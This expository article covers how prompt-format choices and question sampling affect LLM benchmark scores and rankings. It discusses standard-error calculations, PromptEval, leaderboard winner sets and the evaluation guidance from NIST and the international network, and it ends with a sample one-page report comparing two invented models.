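Sometimes the format hardly matters to the ranking. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. For most models, accuracy on a single subject varied by around 10 points between the best and worst template, but the average over all 57 subjects varied much less. Different templates worked well on different subjects for most of the models, so the effects partly canceled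 out. Averaging over many varied tasks therefore gives some of the benefit of averaging over formats, even when only one format is used.

Testing every model in the same format won't completely cancel the format's effect on their comparison, and results from one format can't show how much of that effect remains. Li, Wu and colleagues warn in *Instance-level Randomization* that a fixed setting can therefore make comparisons unfair. When a ranking is close, the only way to find out whether it depends on the format is to run more formats.

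### How much uncertainty remains

Suppose that a model's scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across formats, and that it answers 70 percent of 1,000 questions correctly. The choice of format and the choice of questions are separate sources of error, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{F}+\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation across formats, *F* is the number of formats, *a* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of questions. The second term alone gives √(0.21/1000), or 1.45 points. With one format, the standard error is √(3² + 1.45²) = 3.3 points. With the average of ten formats it is √(3²/10 + 1.45²) = 1.7 points. The table gives the standard error in points for other combinations.

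| Formats | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With 1,000 questions, going from ten formats to 100 barely reduces the error, because more formats don't remove the error from the choice of questions. (The formula slightly overstates this error for several formats, since averaging also smooths out answers that flip between them.) With one format, using ten times as many questions also helps very little. An evaluator who can make 10,000 calls per model should use ten formats and 1,000 questions, which gives an error of 1.7 points, instead of one format and 10,000 questions, which gives 3.0.

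OLMES uses a random sample of 1,000 questions from most benchmarks with more than 1,500. Gu and colleagues argue that other sources of variation, such as prompt formatting, would generally outweigh the precision gained from more questions. The table supports them, but the same argument is a reason to use the saved compute to test more formats, which OLMES doesn't do.

The figures also apply to the gap between two models if the gap has a standard deviation of 3 points across formats and the models differ on 20 percent of the questions, as in the earlier examples. A lead then has to be about 6.5 points in one format, or 3.3 points averaged over ten formats, to be significant at the 5 percent level.

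All this assumes that the evaluator draws the formats at random from the set the score is meant to represent. Ten formats chosen because they looked sensible are not a random sample. Polo and colleagues list how to choose the set to draw from as an open question.

An evaluator can average over formats without extra runs by drawing a random format for each question. If the pool of formats is large, the standard error for 1,000 questions is 1.45 points, compared with 3.3 when every question uses the same format. Two models being compared should get the same format on any given question, so that the comparison stays paired.

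Mizrahi and colleagues used this method, repeated 20 times, to estimate the average scores of four OpenAI models over many instructions. The benchmark's original instructions gave a higher score than the estimated average in 72.5 percent of cases. For davinci, the oldest of the four, the difference averaged 21 points. Because the method tests each format on only a few questions, it provides little information about the spread of scores across formats.

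### Estimating the whole range from a few runs

Running 100 templates on all of MMLU takes about 1.4 million calls per model. PromptEval, the method that Polo and colleagues propose, estimates the scores of all 100 from a small sample of these calls. It borrows a model from educational testing, where students don't all answer the same questions. In its simplest version, the probability of a correct answer is

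$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_f-\beta_q)}}$$

where θ<sub>f</sub> describes how well the language model does in format *f*, and β<sub>q</sub> is the difficulty of question *q*. With θ = 0.5 and β = −0.4, the probability is 0.71. In a worse format with θ = 0, it falls to 0.60 for the same question.

The program picks format-question pairs so that each format gets about the same number of questions and each question appears in about the same number of formats. It runs the language model on these pairs, then fits the θs and βs to the results, and the fitting takes a few seconds on a laptop. For every pair it didn't run, it fills in the predicted probability. It then averages over the questions to estimate a score for each format, and sorts the 100 scores to show the whole distribution.

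On MMLU, this gave accurate estimates with 28,000 to 56,000 calls, as many as two to four ordinary runs. The median takes the fewest calls to estimate, and the extremes take more. FormatSpread searches only for the extremes. More elaborate versions of the method also use features of each format, such as whether it contains dashes or colons, so that results from one format inform the estimates for similar ones. These versions were usually more accurate, though hand-coded features did badly on LMENTRY.

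The simple formula assumes that a format makes every question easier or harder by the same amount. This assumption is wrong for a format that pushes a model toward option A, which helps when A is correct and hurts otherwise. The estimate of the format's overall score should be less affected, because the questions run in each format are a random sample.

An evaluator who has the distribution of scores across formats can report percentiles instead of the best and worst scores, because percentiles don't keep moving apart as the number of formats grows. Polo and colleagues suggest the median for typical use and the 95th percentile for what an expert could achieve. The 5th percentile indicates how well the model would do for a customer who knows nothing about prompts.

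PromptEval was also applied to the instructions of an LLM judge. GPT-4o-mini compared the answers of four similar models under 100 versions of its prompt, and the models' ranking changed in 36 percent of those versions. Evaluators who use an LLM judge should therefore sample the judge's prompts as well.

### Naming a set of possible winners

Some models' scores are too close to rank reliably, even without format effects. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, an ICML 2026 paper, used data modeled on Hugging Face's second Open LLM Leaderboard and found that the top-ranked model was truly the best only 0 to 58 percent of the time. The paper proposes publishing a set of plausible winners.

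The method repeatedly resamples the benchmark's items and scores all models on each sample to show how much their score gaps vary by chance. A model stays in the set unless it trails the leader by more than chance can explain. The cutoff accounts for the number of models compared, so that the set includes the truly best model at least 95 percent of the time. On six tasks, these sets contained 8 to 35 models.

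In the paper's term "prompt resampling", "prompt" almost certainly means a test question rather than a format. The method needs only "per-prompt scores", which a leaderboard already has after running every question in one format. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* uses "shared-prompt" in the same sense, for models that answer the same questions. The sets of 8 to 35 models therefore reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. To include the uncertainty from formats, an evaluator would run the questions in several formats and resample both, which would normally make the sets larger.

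Other work on question sampling also casts doubt on close rankings. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compares the number of questions in a benchmark with the number needed to detect the observed lead 80 percent of the time. By the standard calculation, detecting a two-point lead between models that differ on 20 percent of the questions takes about 3,900 questions. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, but four of the nine neighboring pairs among its top ten models needed more. That count rose to six pairs after Kotawala allowed for similarity between questions on the same subject.

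Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, repeatedly re-ranked all 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, using a smaller random sample of the tasks each time. Thirteen entries were in the top tier, meaning their ranges of plausible ranks overlapped. The two leaders tied at 79.2 percent, and the researchers attribute 0.9 points of that score to the luck that comes with being first. Seven of the 13 record improvements in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

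### What official guidance asks for

Nine countries and the European Union have joint guidance for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It recommends always marking every model's answers the same way, but allows prompts and settings to differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because evaluators learn little about a model's abilities from a prompt that doesn't work for it. Evaluators can therefore use either a fixed format or each model's best format, depending on their purpose.

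Evaluators who tune prompts should do so on separate questions from those used for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score. This prevents the winner's curse but makes the final score much less precise. A benchmark of 1,000 questions would have only 200 to 300 left for scoring, and the error from the choice of questions would rise from 1.45 points to between 2.6 and 3.2. The network says that a very large benchmark doesn't need to use such a large share for tuning.

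It also recommends that evaluators record every setting they tried, including those they discarded, and keep full logs with the prompt templates, marking method, model version and provider. They should check that early results roughly match published scores, because a wrong chat template can weaken a model without any obvious sign. They should also publish standard errors or confidence intervals.

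The guidance doesn't require results in several formats. An evaluator could follow all of it, test a model in one format and report a standard error of 1.45 points, even though the standard error is 3.3 points when it includes variation from the choice of format.

In January 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, released a draft of similar guidance, AI 800-2, and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary. The network's document, published in July, builds on that draft. It also cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is closer to a requirement. Under the code, evaluations must be reproducible and have internal and external validity.

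A companion report, AI 800-3 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), recommends statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty, as PromptEval does, and split the variation in scores by source. NIST demonstrates the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. Evaluators who test more than one format could add a term for format and estimate how much of the variation it explains.

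In practice, many evaluations still use a single arbitrary prompt, often while acknowledging that this is a flaw, as *ReliableEval* (2025) points out.

### A model report

The following report compares two invented models, P and Q, on a multiple-choice benchmark. It would fit on one page, and the prompts and logs would be in a public folder.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact version, provider, date of the runs, reasoning setting and temperature for each |
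| Questions | 1,000, with their identifiers; none used for tuning |
| Exact prompts | All ten templates as files, plus one complete prompt per model as sent, including the chat template, spaces and line breaks |
| Formats sampled | Ten, drawn at random from a published grammar of separators, spacing and option labels; list published before the first run |
| Examples and option order | Five fixed examples; correct answers spread evenly over the four positions |
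| Marking method | Written answers, read by a published rule; an LLM judge with the answer key reads whatever the rule can't; 200 verdicts checked by hand |
| Unreadable answers | P 0.3%, Q 0.4% |
| P's scores in formats 1 to 10 | 72, 70, 75, 68, 73, 66, 71, 74, 67, 74 |
| Q's scores in formats 1 to 10 | 69, 70, 70, 66, 67, 68, 66, 72, 66, 66 |
| Mean and standard error | P 71.0 ± 1.7, Q 68.0 ± 1.6 |
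| Spread | P 9 points, Q 6 points |
| Paired difference | P leads by 3.0 points on average; ahead in eight formats, level in one, behind in one |
| Standard error of the difference | 1.7 points (1.0 from formats, 1.4 from questions) |
| 95% interval | −0.3 to 6.3 points |
| Other runs | Two trial runs of 20 questions each, logs included |

Scores from format 5 alone would put P ahead by 6 points, while scores from format 6 alone would put Q ahead by 2. The average difference favors P, but its interval includes zero, so the report should list both models as possible winners.

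Adding questions would narrow the interval more efficiently than adding formats. If the average lead stayed at 3.0 points, asking 3,000 questions in the same ten formats would require three times as many model responses and narrow the interval to between 0.5 and 5.5 points. Asking the original 1,000 questions in 100 formats would require ten times as many responses and give an interval of 0.2 to 5.8 points.
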